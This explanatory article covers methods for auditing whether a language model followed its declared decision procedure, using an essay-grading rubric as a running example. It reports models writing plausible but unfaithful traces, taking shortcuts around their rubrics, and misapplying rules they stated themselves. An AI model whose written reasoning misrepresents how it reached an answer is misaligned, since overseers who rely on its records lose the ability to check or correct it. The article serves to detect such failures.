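# Auditing whether a model followed its declared decision procedure

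## What it means for a model to follow its declared procedure

A language model generates text from a prompt by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one and adding it to the text. Developers use language models in systems that check facts, support medical diagnosis and grade students' work. The people who run these systems usually want more than a verdict, so they give the model a rubric, checklist or policy to decide by, or ask it how it decides, and keep what it writes. A model's *declared procedure* is the set of steps, rules or factors that these people give it or that it describes as its own. A *trace* is the written record of steps that comes with an answer. It can be a *structured trace*, which has named fields or steps like a filled-in rubric, or *free-text reasoning*, also called a chain of thought, which is ordinary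 prose.

An auditor of such a system wants to know whether the steps in the trace produced the answer. This matters because people act on traces. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) studies systems in which the model must fill in a checklist or rubric before it decides. Users of these systems expect that if they correct an entry, as a teacher might change one rubric mark, the decision will reflect the correction. If the entries did not produce the decision, correcting them may have no effect.

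Suppose a model grades school essays on four true/false items: whether the essay states a thesis (3 points), backs the thesis with evidence (2 points), answers a counter-argument (2 points), and names its sources (1 point). The grade is the sum of the points for the items marked true. For one essay, the model records true, true, false, true and gives 6 out of 8. The sum is correct, but that doesn't establish that the model used the four marks to produce the grade.

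### Input, trace and answer

The model generates its trace and then its answer as a single sequence. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of causal judgement, treats each token in this sequence as dependent on the prompt and all the tokens before it. So when the grading model writes the grade, it has both the essay and the filled rubric as input, and nothing in the way it generates text restricts it to the rubric.

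Let X be the input, M the trace and Y the answer. The declared procedure describes a single path, X → M → Y, in which the essay determines the marks and the marks determine the grade. But X can also affect Y directly. The model might respond to the essay's length or polished vocabulary and give a grade that does not depend on the four items. A path from input to answer that bypasses the steps in the trace is called a *shortcut*.

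Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect by the path it takes, makes this picture more precise. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies it to language models. The problem's indirect effect on the answer passes through the reasoning, and its direct effect does not. If a grader follows its rubric strictly, the essay has no direct effect on the grade. In symbols, P(Y | X, M) = P(Y | M), where X is the essay, M the marks and Y the grade. Two different essays with the same four marks must then get the same grade. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar condition to models that drive cars, and describes the result as an action generated through the trace rather than alongside it.

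Real models need not be at either extreme. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes four possible structures. In a causal chain, the trace alone determines the answer. In a common cause, the instruction influences both the trace and the answer, but the trace does not influence the answer. In full connection, both the instruction and the trace influence the answer. Under isolation, neither influences it, as when the model recalls a memorised answer to the question. One model can show different structures on different tasks. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) classed GPT-4 as a common cause on addition and a causal chain on multiplication.

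In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show that models can often get from problem to answer by the direct arrow, without a valid trace. They trained small models on arithmetic word problems, each paired with the worked solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models wrote traces about the wrong problem every time, yet answered 82% of problems correctly within the range of difficulty they had trained on. Most of that success came on short problems. At fifteen operations, accuracy was down to about 20%, not far above the 15% that a program would score by always answering zero. The direct route worked when the problem was easy enough to solve without written steps, as are many of the judgements that people use a rubric for.

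Ordinary training does little to stop a model from taking a shortcut to an answer and writing a neat trace of steps it didn't follow. Puduppully and colleagues point out that prominent published recipes for training reasoning models reward a correct final answer, and sometimes the right output format, but don't score the intermediate steps. If its answer is right, a model that takes the shortcut earns the same reward as one that works through the steps.

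### Three kinds of declaration

What counts as a departure from the procedure depends on who declared it and when.

An operator can prescribe the declared procedure, as with the essay rubric. Someone other than the model wrote the rubric before the model saw any essay, so the auditor knows what each step requires. In the best case, the auditor can also compute the answer that a given trace implies. Somov and colleagues chose their tasks for this property. A fixed function takes M to Y, as addition takes four marks to a grade, so every possible trace has exactly one right answer.

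A model can also state a rule beforehand. For example, when asked how it grades, it might say that it never considers length. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models when they refuse requests in each of 45 categories of harm and what would make them comply, then tested the same models in fresh conversations that contained none of their answers. Earlier work on rule-following had tested rules supplied by researchers, whereas Mittal tested each model against rules it had stated itself. Mittal claims to have elicited only the policy a model will state, not its internal policy. A mismatch therefore shows that the stated rule misdescribes the behaviour, but not whether the model broke a rule it had or never had that rule.

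Reasons reported with the answer are the loosest kind of declaration. For example, the grader writes that it gave a 6 because the evidence was strong but the essay ignored the other side. These reasons apply only to that case, and no separate text specifies what they should contain. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues propose three requirements for such reasons: the steps must be sound, the answer must causally depend on them, and they must disclose all the relevant causes. Their test for dependence is to reverse an assertion. If the answer stays the same, the assertion was irrelevant. Reasons that the model writes after the grade cannot have produced it, because each token depends only on earlier ones. At most, they can accurately describe how the model reached the grade.

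### Four properties of a trace

A trace is *well formed* if it conforms to its schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields the trace must have and which values each may take. It is *correct* if its entries are true of the input and its steps are valid. It is *consistent* if its content implies the answer given, whether or not it produced that answer. It is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

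If the essay has no thesis, the record true, true, false, true is still well formed, but it is incorrect. A program can detect this error only if it has the correct entries to compare against. The word problems that Puduppully and colleagues used make this possible, because the generator keeps a list of which quantities each step should use. They also trained a model on valid solutions only. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid traces, and more than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. In one problem, the number of salivary glands in a manatee and the number of manatees in a salt marsh are both 21, so a step that adds the second where the first belongs gets the right total from the wrong quantity.

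Now suppose the marks are right and the grade is 7. The trace is then correct but inconsistent. Somov and colleagues print a record with a mismatch between marks and grade, in which Qwen-3 8B marked a chemistry answer on eight items and was told to give a grade equal to the number of items marked true. It marked four items true, two of them wrongly, and gave a 6. The paper describes this checklist as supporting a 6, but the counting rule in its own prompt gives a 4. A mismatch like this doesn't establish that the model ignored its marks, because it may have used them and added badly. Somov and colleagues warn that a model can have difficulty carrying out the final computation internally.

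For an auditor, the most important distinction is between a consistent record and a faithful one. Suppose the model settled on 6 because the essay was long and fluent, and then filled in marks that add up to 6. Four true/false items allow sixteen records, and only two of them sum to 6, one marking only item 2 false and the other marking only item 3 false. The model may well have picked the one that also fits the essay. That record would be well formed, correct and consistent, but it would misrepresent how the model reached the grade. Foutter and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that faithful traces pass every consistency check, but that a model can also pass them all while computing its action by a path that bypasses the trace.

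A trace can be faithful without being correct, so the four properties are not successive levels. If a model mistakes a vague opening sentence for a thesis, marks item 1 true and adds 3 points, its trace is incorrect but faithful to what it did. Barez and colleagues would not call it faithful, because their definition requires sound steps as well as an accurate account of the decision. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats validity and faithfulness as separate targets of evaluation. Separating them is more useful for an audit because the two failures need different remedies. A misread thesis calls for a better reader or a clearer rubric, but neither will help with a model that never used the rubric.

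### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for this sense of "faithful." The paper contrasts it with *plausible*, which describes how convincing an explanation is to people. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training ties them to the model's actual decision. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, worse than an obviously bad one.

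Two of their guidelines apply directly to audits. The first is that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. A reader who knew how the model decided would not need the explanation, and one who does not know can only report how convincing it sounds. The second is that evaluators should not compare explanations with answers that humans marked as right, because that measures what the model should have done. If a panel of teachers approves the essay record, they have therefore shown that it is plausible and probably correct, but not that it is faithful.

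Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against a yes-or-no verdict. Because any explanation simplifies, they argue, a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and requires that a check be able to count against the explanation. For the grader, the audit then measures how often the marks determine the grade, and for which essays.

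### Reasoning before the visible trace

The diagram so far assumes that the model writes the rubric first, but many current models generate hidden reasoning before it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, explains that these models generate internal reasoning tokens before they respond, and that developers can request a summary but cannot see the tokens. Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, that a different model writes the summaries, and that users cannot switch thinking off on several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The hidden reasoning is ordinary text. As *what is reasoning* shows with OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS, the model writes it into a separate channel before the final answer, and software then splits the two streams.

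Fu and colleagues represent this stage with a separate variable, T, between the input and the visible steps. The grader may have evaluated the essay and determined all four marks and the 6 in T, in which case the rubric it then prints describes earlier work. That description may be accurate, but it may also be *post-hoc reasoning*, written after the answer is already settled inside the model, and a reader of the rubric cannot tell which.

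A model's visible steps can still affect its answer when it has reasoned privately first. When Fu and colleagues replaced the private reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, with random content and kept its visible steps, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.6% to 99.4%. When they kept the private reasoning and randomised the visible steps, accuracy fell to 27.8%. At least on that task, the model relied on the visible steps, which it had written last.

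### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

*Behavioural* evidence about faithfulness comes from what the model writes and how that changes when someone alters the prompt or the trace. *Mechanistic* evidence comes from the model's internals, chiefly its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. For example, in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) measure how far the activations at each reasoning step point in a direction associated with unsafe requests, whatever the text at that step mentions. Foutter and colleagues instead reserve "behavioural" for what an observer can learn from unaltered traces, and count any claim that depends on intervening in the trace as mechanistic.

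Applied to the essay record, the main kinds of audit look like this.

| Audit | What the auditor checks | What would count against the record |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Four items, each true or false, and a grade from 0 to 8 | A missing item, or "partly" in a true/false field |
| Agreement | 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 against the grade | Any grade other than 6 |
| Trace edit | Item 2 changed to false, same essay, new grade requested | The grade stays at 6 instead of falling to 4 |
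| Input perturbation | An answer to a counter-argument added to the essay; separately, only the student's name changed | The grade fails to rise to 8 after the addition, or moves with the name |
| Internals | Whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can read the grade before the model writes item 1; whether steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, shifts the grade | An early grade that persists whatever marks follow |

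The form and agreement checks need only the stored record. Editing the trace tests the arrow from M to Y directly, and perturbing the input can expose an arrow from X to Y that no rubric item accounts for. If a probe detects the grade before the model writes its first mark, the result needs careful interpretation, because the model could have already judged all four items internally.

The methods an auditor can use often depend on their access to the model. Probes and steering require its weights. Even a trace edit requires the auditor to insert an altered rubric into the model's output and have it continue from there. Somov and colleagues used only open models because most closed ones do not allow that degree of control. An outside auditor of a closed grader may only be able to read the stored records and submit more essays.

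## Checking the form of a trace: schemas and structural audits

Form checks are the cheapest audits, because a program can run them on the stored record of every essay a grader has marked.

### Validating a record against a schema

Many structured traces are written in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. Their schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, which Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SLOT*, describe as one of the most widely used formats for structured output. A schema for the essay grader could look like this:

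```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "thesis":          {"type": "boolean"},
    "evidence":        {"type": "boolean"},
    "counterargument": {"type": "boolean"},
    "sources":         {"type": "boolean"},
    "grade": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 8}
  },
  "required": ["thesis", "evidence", "counterargument",
               "sources", "grade"],
  "additionalProperties": false
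}
```

A validator first tries to parse the text as JSON, which fails if a bracket is missing or the model has written a sentence before the record. It then confirms that the record has all five required fields and no others. Finally, it checks that each mark is true or false and that the grade is a whole number from 0 to 8. A mark of "partly" fails on type, and a grade of 9 fails on range. A record with the marks true, true, false, true passes with a grade of 6 but also with a grade of 2, because this schema doesn't connect the marks to the grade.

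Developers can add checks that go beyond the schema. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool that asks students questions about their argumentative essays. Its schema requires a field for each question and another for the passage that prompted it, though the model may leave the passage field empty. The server then checks that each quoted passage appears word for word in the essay and silently drops any that does not. This protects students from invented quotations, but it would also hide those quotations from an auditor, who would want to know how often the model invents them. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of order-taking agents, recommends logging the model's output and the checker's decision together.

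### Constrained decoding

Validation finds malformed records after the model has written them. *Constrained decoding* prevents them. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rule, which in simplified notation is

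q(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is allowed, and 0 otherwise,

where p(v) is the model's own probability for the token and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Developers can get this as a standard service. OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide promises that a response will always follow the supplied schema, with no required field missing and no invalid value.

Suppose that, without constraints, the grader would mark the evidence item "partly" with probability 0.5, "true" with 0.3 and "false" with 0.2. The schema rules out "partly", so Z is 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.6 for true and 0.4 for false. The record will show a definite mark, with no sign that the model's first choice was "partly". A similar loss can happen to a whole response. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), GPT-4o-mini designed electronic circuits, and three of its outputs (2.0%) broke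 the schema, including a conversational reply in Spanish. Constrained decoding would have blocked that reply, but according to the paper, blocking an invalid token doesn't recover what the user asked for.

Under constrained decoding, a model produces a valid record with probability 1 whether it follows the rubric or takes a shortcut. The ratio P(valid | followed) / P(valid | shortcut) is therefore 1, so a valid record should not change the auditor's opinion about whether the model followed the rubric. Even without the constraint, validity is weak evidence, because a capable model can fill in a form correctly however it reached its answer.

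Validity doesn't guarantee correct content either. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested constrained decoding on function calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software. For Qwen3-8B, the share of outputs in a valid format rose by 15.5 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 5.5 points. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and the constraint did not improve their accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-14B under two constrained-decoding programs on the same set of factual descriptions. Both gave 100% schema accuracy, but the similarity of the content to the reference answers was 79.3% with one program and 53.5% with the other. JSON output can even contain all the right values in the wrong places. In *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), models usually made this error by moving whole records.

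In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, enforcing a schema cut the rate of unsafe outputs from Llama-3.1-8B from 13.3% to 8.3%, though it made no clear difference to the accuracy of most models. A rigid schema may also hurt small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that they may need to write out intermediate work, which the schema forces into fields designed for software.

### The order of the fields

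When a model generates text from left to right, marks it writes after the grade cannot have produced that grade. Field order is therefore unusually useful to an auditor, because few other features of a record's form can rule out a causal claim.

Some systems put the answer first on purpose. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model judging other models' work against a rubric to generate its verdict before its explanation. Others put the answer first by accident. In *Output order in structured outputs*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer who wanted Gemini to reason before classifying an image reports that the "primary_categories" field arrived before the "reasoning" field. When the developer renamed "reasoning" to "explanation", it came first. The service was probably sorting the fields alphabetically. Another forum post, *Does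 Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, quotes Gemini documentation that describes this as the default. Google later announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* that output from Gemini 2.5 and newer models would follow the schema's order.

Alphabetical order would be a serious problem for the essay grader. The fields would be counterargument, evidence, grade, sources, thesis, so the model would write the grade before it marked the sources and the thesis, which is worth the most points. It could then choose those two marks to fit the grade, and the record would still add up. An auditor needs to know the order in which the model generated the fields, and a stored file may not show it, because JSON treats the fields of an object as unordered and software may rearrange them when it saves the record.

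A model's answer can change depending on whether it states the answer before or after its reasoning. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) asked models each question twice, once with the answer first and once with the reasoning first, and found that the two answers disagreed often enough for the comparison to serve as a test of reliability. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a structured reasoning prompt stopped helping when the model had to state its conclusion first.

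A grade that comes first could still rest on careful judgements of all four items if the model reasoned privately before it wrote any field. Diffusion language models can fill in different parts of a text in any order, and *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) explains that the order of their output need not reflect the order of their reasoning.

### Recording a decision before acting on it

Order also matters when a model is an *agent*, meaning that it acts through other software, because it could act first and write its justification afterwards. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a schema for agent records and a rule against this: the system may not save a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation until a record with a verdict exists.

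A TRACE record has fields for the claim and its type, the premises and evidence, the objections, the tests the claim failed, whatever is still missing, and the verdict. It also lists the versions of the schema and policy that applied. The storage service validates each submitted record. If the record fails, the service lists the violations and stores nothing. Nobody can edit a stored record, so corrections go in as linked revisions. Software that acts on records must treat an incomplete or unreadable one as a reason not to act, and must add its own decision to the record.

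Chang and Chang illustrate this with a made-up flood rescue. A model predicts with confidence that a rescue plan will succeed, but other scores show that the prediction has little support. The record's verdict is to defer, so the system holds the plan and requests a drone observation. It then approves a different route based on a revised record. They make no claim about performance.

Such a log would let an auditor establish what was on record when the system acted and which policy it acted under. It would not establish that the recorded reasons led to the decision, because the schema accepts any valid record, including one written entirely by a single model call. Chang and Chang anticipate the objection that a model is then auditing itself. They reply that separate, typed fields turn the model's statements into proposals that other checks can test, and that someone still has to measure how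 reliable those statements are.

### Audits of named steps

A fixed list of fields suits a four-item rubric, but many procedures have a number of steps that depends on the case. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, developed checks for traces of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write its reasoning in the style of a log from a Python program. Each step has a name from a small vocabulary, along with its inputs and its output. A step that applies one rule of a clinical score might look like this:

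```
Calling evaluate_rule('heart rate above 90: 1 point', '104')...
...evaluate_rule returned 1
```

The model writes both the call and the result without running a program, so a step can be anything text can express, such as finding a symptom in a doctor's note.

The model first learned from example traces, many of them written by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and then from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the right format. The format did not make the model less accurate on the main tasks. On rule-based medical calculations it scored 43.2%, compared with 38.4% for the same base model trained in a similar way on free-text reasoning.

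These calculations come from MedCalcBenchV2, a cleaned version of an existing benchmark. The prompt supplies either a set of rules or a formula, and the model uses it to compute a quantity from a patient's notes. Leng and colleagues give an example of a flawed trace that reads well. In it, the model uses the wrong measurement for the first rule, skips the second and doesn't check the units for the third, yet still reaches the right answer.

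To catch such flaws, they convert each trace into a table with one row per step and write queries over it, which they call *structured audits*. For example, an early step called analyze_input returns the list of rules. The audit "one eval_rule step per rule" counts the rules in that list, counts the steps that evaluate a rule, and fails the trace if the numbers differ. The researchers wrote the audits by hand after studying training examples. The main results for their model were:

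| Task | Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy of failing traces | Accuracy of passing traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One eval_rule step per rule | 14.0% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Rules | One data-extraction step per rule | 13.2% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Rules | Rule scores added correctly | 20.3% | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Formulas | Result formatted well | 22.0% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Formulas | Arithmetic exactly correct | 49.0% | 0.84 | 0.83 |

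All three differences on the rules task are statistically significant, and neither difference on the formula task is. Traces with the wrong number of evaluation steps were less than half as likely to end in a correct answer as traces that passed the check, but more than half of the traces that passed still gave a wrong answer.

Almost half the traces in the last row failed an arithmetic check with no loss of accuracy, because the audit applies a stricter standard than the benchmark. The audit uses Python to test whether an expression has exactly the same value before and after the model simplifies it, while the benchmark accepts any answer within a set tolerance of the target. A model that simplifies 70/3 to 23.33 fails the audit, but its final answer can easily be close enough for the benchmark. Most of the 49% therefore reflects harmless differences such as rounding, not faulty reasoning.

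Accuracy is also an imperfect standard for judging these audits. Leng and colleagues show that traces that fail are more often wrong, but an auditor of procedure wants to know whether the model applied every rule. If the model skipped a rule that would have added no points, its answer is still correct even though the trace departs from the procedure. Hard cases could also partly explain the link with accuracy, by causing both skipped steps and wrong answers. Consistent with this, when Leng and colleagues used audits to decide which problems the model should attempt more often, accuracy did not rise significantly above that of a single attempt. They suggest that the flagged traces may come from problems the model can't solve however many times it tries.

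### Typicality audits

Writing a separate set of queries for each task takes work, so Leng and colleagues also tried *typicality audits*, which learn what a normal trace looks like. These audits discard the inputs and outputs, keep only the sequence of step names, and fit a statistical model to many such sequences. The statistical model gives each trace a probability. It never uses information about which answers were correct.

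A simple version multiplies the probabilities of each step given the one before it. Suppose that after a model evaluates a rule, it adds the result to the running score 95% of the time and moves on to the next patient measurement 5% of the time. For a trace with three rules, adding the result every time contributes 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Skipping the addition once contributes 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045. The second trace is about 19 times less probable, so an auditor can spot the omission without having written a rule for it.

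Leng and colleagues ranked the traces by probability and compared the top third with the bottom third, leaving the middle third unclassified. On the formula task, using a hidden Markov model, one of their statistical models, accuracy was 97% in the most typical third and 72% in the least typical third. On the rules task, using a simpler model that only counts step names, the figures were 57% and 32%.

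The method failed when Leng and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rules task. With the same kind of hidden Markov model, the least typical traces were 46% accurate and the most typical only 32%. This is the reverse of what the method requires, though the difference was not statistically significant. Claude answered only 38.7% of these problems correctly, and they suggest that when a model is often wrong, its typical reasoning may be wrong too. The same weakness would affect an audit of procedure. If a grader skips the counter-argument item on most essays, skipping it is typical, and the audit will flag the few essays on which the grader followed the rubric.

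### Whether a step uses only its declared inputs

The log-like format came from *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers. It introduced *Program Trace Prompting*, which gets an existing model to write such traces by showing it a few examples, with no training. Cohen and Cohen tested the method on 23 varied reasoning tasks, mainly with Anthropic's Sonnet 3. On average, 99.3% of the steps were well formed, and accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary free-text reasoning.

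Because the steps were separate, Cohen and Cohen could look for the source of each wrong answer. In a sample of traces, 11.7% ended in a wrong answer, and for most of these they could identify a step with an incorrect output. The remaining 2.6% of traces, or 22.2% of the errors, had what they call *non-local errors*: every step looked right by itself, but the steps did not fit together. In one example, the model has to decide whether it makes sense to say that the footballer Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown. One step correctly returns "soccer" for Cazorla. The step that compares the two sports then receives "rugby" instead and correctly finds that rugby is compatible with a touchdown, which leads to the wrong answer. Checking each step separately would miss this error, but an audit can catch it by testing whether each input matches the earlier output it should have come from. More than 80%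 of the non-local errors occurred in three tasks. They were more common where the sequence of steps varied a lot from case to case, but the number of steps made almost no difference.

Cohen and Cohen also asked whether a step depends only on the inputs it lists. They call such a step *modular*. In symbols, if step i has name F, listed inputs X and output Y, it is modular when

P(Y | F, X) = P(Y | F, X, everything earlier in the trace).

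The inputs listed for a step can be misleading. In one experiment, the comparison step in the sports task was changed to list only one of the two sports, which should have made comparison impossible. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 98.4% compared with 97.4% before. The other sport still appeared earlier in the trace, and the model evidently used it.

To detect this, Cohen and Cohen run the step by itself, giving the model only the listed inputs. They then insert the new output into the trace and let the model continue. With the altered sports step, the new output agreed with the original only 56.8% of the time, yet final accuracy was still 97.4%, because the model often corrected for this by adding a second comparison with the whole trace in view. An auditor who checked only final answers would have missed the problem, so they also compare the number and order of steps. As a control, they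 cut the trace at the same point and regenerate the rest without changing anything, since restarting can itself alter what follows.

Most steps passed. Of 25 steps from 12 language tasks, three showed a significant change, and restarting might explain one of those. The other two came from one task, finding errors in translations. On the algorithmic tasks, one step was clearly not modular, another probably was not, and three gave unclear results. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because a larger sample might reveal a dependence that this one missed. The test also goes beyond checking form, since it requires changing the trace and rerunning the model.

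### Traces that the auditor cannot read

All these checks require a readable trace. Sometimes the model reaches its token limit before it gives an answer, or writes the answer in a form that the software can't parse. How the auditor counts these cases can change the result.

In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) tested whether models under pressure choose options that do irreversible ecological harm. Their first protocol allowed only a few tokens for the choice. Two reasoning models used up those tokens on reasoning, and about 95% of their responses contained no readable choice. In the wider comparison, two models scored a perfect 0.00 for harmful choices under the short limit, but 0.173 and 0.136 when they had room to finish. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the protocols, which agreed only to within about 0.1 on models that don't reason first. Even so,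 the perfect scores are poor evidence of good behaviour, because the models didn't have room to finish.

To fix this, Northen and Wang let the model finish reasoning and then made a second, schema-constrained call to extract its choice. This produced a readable answer for at least 96% of items on every affected model. They also label each item with the method that recovered its answer. In a later survey, three open models gave a readable choice on only 45%, 35% and 25% of items even with this method, and Northen and Wang declined to publish scores for them.

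Suppose an auditor can read 45% of a grader's traces and finds a skipped item in 10% of those. The rate across all traces could be anywhere from 4.5%, if none of the unreadable traces skipped an item, to 59.5%, if all of them did. Reporting 10% assumes that the unreadable traces are like the readable ones, which is unlikely if long, difficult cases are the ones cut off by the length limit.

Unreadable output can also bias a comparison between formats. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that models produced more parsing errors when they wrote their reasoning before the answer. If an auditor counts every parsing error as a wrong answer, the reasoning-first format will look worse than it is.

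The same problem arises within a single record when later fields depend on earlier ones. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had GPT-4o fill in a schema describing what online comments imply. Its entries for the subject of each implication had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false entries) of 0.54 when earlier mistakes were carried forward, and 0.76 when only comments where the model and the annotator agreed that there was an implication were counted. An audit report needs to state which scoring method it uses and how many traces it left out.

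### What form checks can establish

A failed form check can prove that a trace doesn't document the whole procedure, as when the rubric has four items and the trace has only three marks. The model may have judged the fourth item in hidden reasoning, but the operator has no record of it.

A pass establishes much less. Leng and colleagues compare their audits to software tests, which can miss a fault that nobody thought to test for. A model might pass every audit while reasoning incorrectly, and the audits usually can't detect a step with the right form but the wrong content. On the rules task, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the wrong number of rule-checking steps in only 1.6% of its traces, against 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Yet it was less accurate, at 31.1% against 38.7%, because it laid out the steps correctly and then made mistakes in carrying them out.

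## Checking whether the answer agrees with the trace

A form check doesn't test whether the essay grader's marks support its grade. To test that, an auditor has to work out which grade the marks in the trace imply and compare it with the grade the model gave.

### Recomputing the answer

When a fixed rule takes the trace to the answer, a program can apply the rule itself. The marks true, true, false, true imply 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 6, so a reported grade of 7 fails. Somov and colleagues express a model's agreement rate over N records as

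F = (number of records where C(m) = y) / N,

where m is the trace, y is the answer and C is the rule. The program applies C to the marks the model actually wrote, right or wrong, so F measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Across twelve open models, this rate ranged from 28% to 92% on chemistry grading, where the rule is a sum of points. Larger models did not always score higher. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 scored 92%, the 8-billion version 63% and the 235-billion version 83%. On another task, the trace was a database query, and the model had to work out what the query would return from a table. No model scored above 66% on this task, and one model's answers never matched the result of its query.

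A failed recomputation proves that the recorded steps and the declared rule do not account for the answer, but it doesn't show why. The low scores on database queries are probably due largely to the difficulty of running a query without a computer. A model can also work out the right value and then report a different one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly, letter by letter, but gave a final answer of 6 or 8 when the trace was long. In a related test, Qwen2.5-3B had to recall a value from about a thousand tokens earlier and failed all 400 times. When the prompt repeated the value at intervals before the question, it succeeded 399 times.

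In other failures, something outside the recorded findings seems to influence the answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model judges with experts who graded students' mathematics. Sometimes the judge named the student's key error but still gave too high a score. The judges tended to be lenient when a solution headed in a plausible direction or reached a correct final result.

A pass makes it unlikely that the grade matches the marks by chance, at least when there are many possible grades. A grade picked at random from 0 to 8 would match the marks one time in nine, and a random yes-or-no verdict would match half the time. But the model may have chosen the marks to fit the grade, or the same overall impression may have produced both. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that sub-scores written in a single call reflect a common impression, which researchers on human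 grading call a halo. Scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the effect in an exploratory test. If a grader likes an essay's style, the halo could raise both the marks and the grade, and the marks would still add up to the grade.

Somov and colleagues don't treat agreement as evidence that the model relied on its trace. Their models often failed to update the answer after an edit to the trace. *RFEVAL* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) likewise makes agreement and causal influence separate conditions for faithful reasoning.

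Recomputation also requires a complete rule. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that define each criterion but not how to combine them. In its travel-planning example, two responses pass different criteria, and the winner depends on weights missing from the rubric. Model judges often named a winner anyway. In 577 cases, they made the same unsupported choice with the responses in either order, always choosing the one that passed more criteria, a method the test had banned. Recomputation could not have shown these verdicts to be wrong, because the rubric allowed either response to win.

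If the essay rubric assigned no points to its items, an auditor could still run a weaker check. An essay that satisfies every item another essay does, plus one more, should not get a lower grade. The auditor could not compare two essays if each satisfied an item the other did not.

### From reasoning to conclusion to action

Some models also act on their answers, and the action may not match the answer. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) studied models playing Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator, and compared each model's reasoning with its stated decision and that decision with the move it sent to the game.

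The second step was very reliable. When the model had to write its decision on a labelled line, the move contradicted the decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang also tried a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and used the last one it found. By that measure, the contradiction rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of these apparent contradictions were measurement errors. Players discuss several moves before they choose one, and the program often picked up a move that the model had rejected. An auditor who extracts a grade from a paragraph could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to require a separate field for the grade.

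To test the first step, Wang had the model write four labelled lines: its equity (roughly, its chance of winning the hand), the pot odds, the rule and the decision. Pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the pot plus that cost, so paying 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or about 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one record, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167 and the correct rule. Under that rule it should have raised, because 0.42 is well above 0.217 (0.167 + 0.05). Haiku called instead, and described the hand as having "marginal strength".

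In 653 of Haiku's decisions, all four lines were readable and the move differed from the simulator's reference move. Haiku's equity estimate was badly wrong in 37.8% of these, and another 28.8% were close calls. In the remaining 33.4%, or 218 decisions, Haiku misapplied its own rule. That is about 11% of all its readable decisions, compared with about 3% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang searched for misapplied rules only among moves that differed from the reference, so the full rate could be higher.

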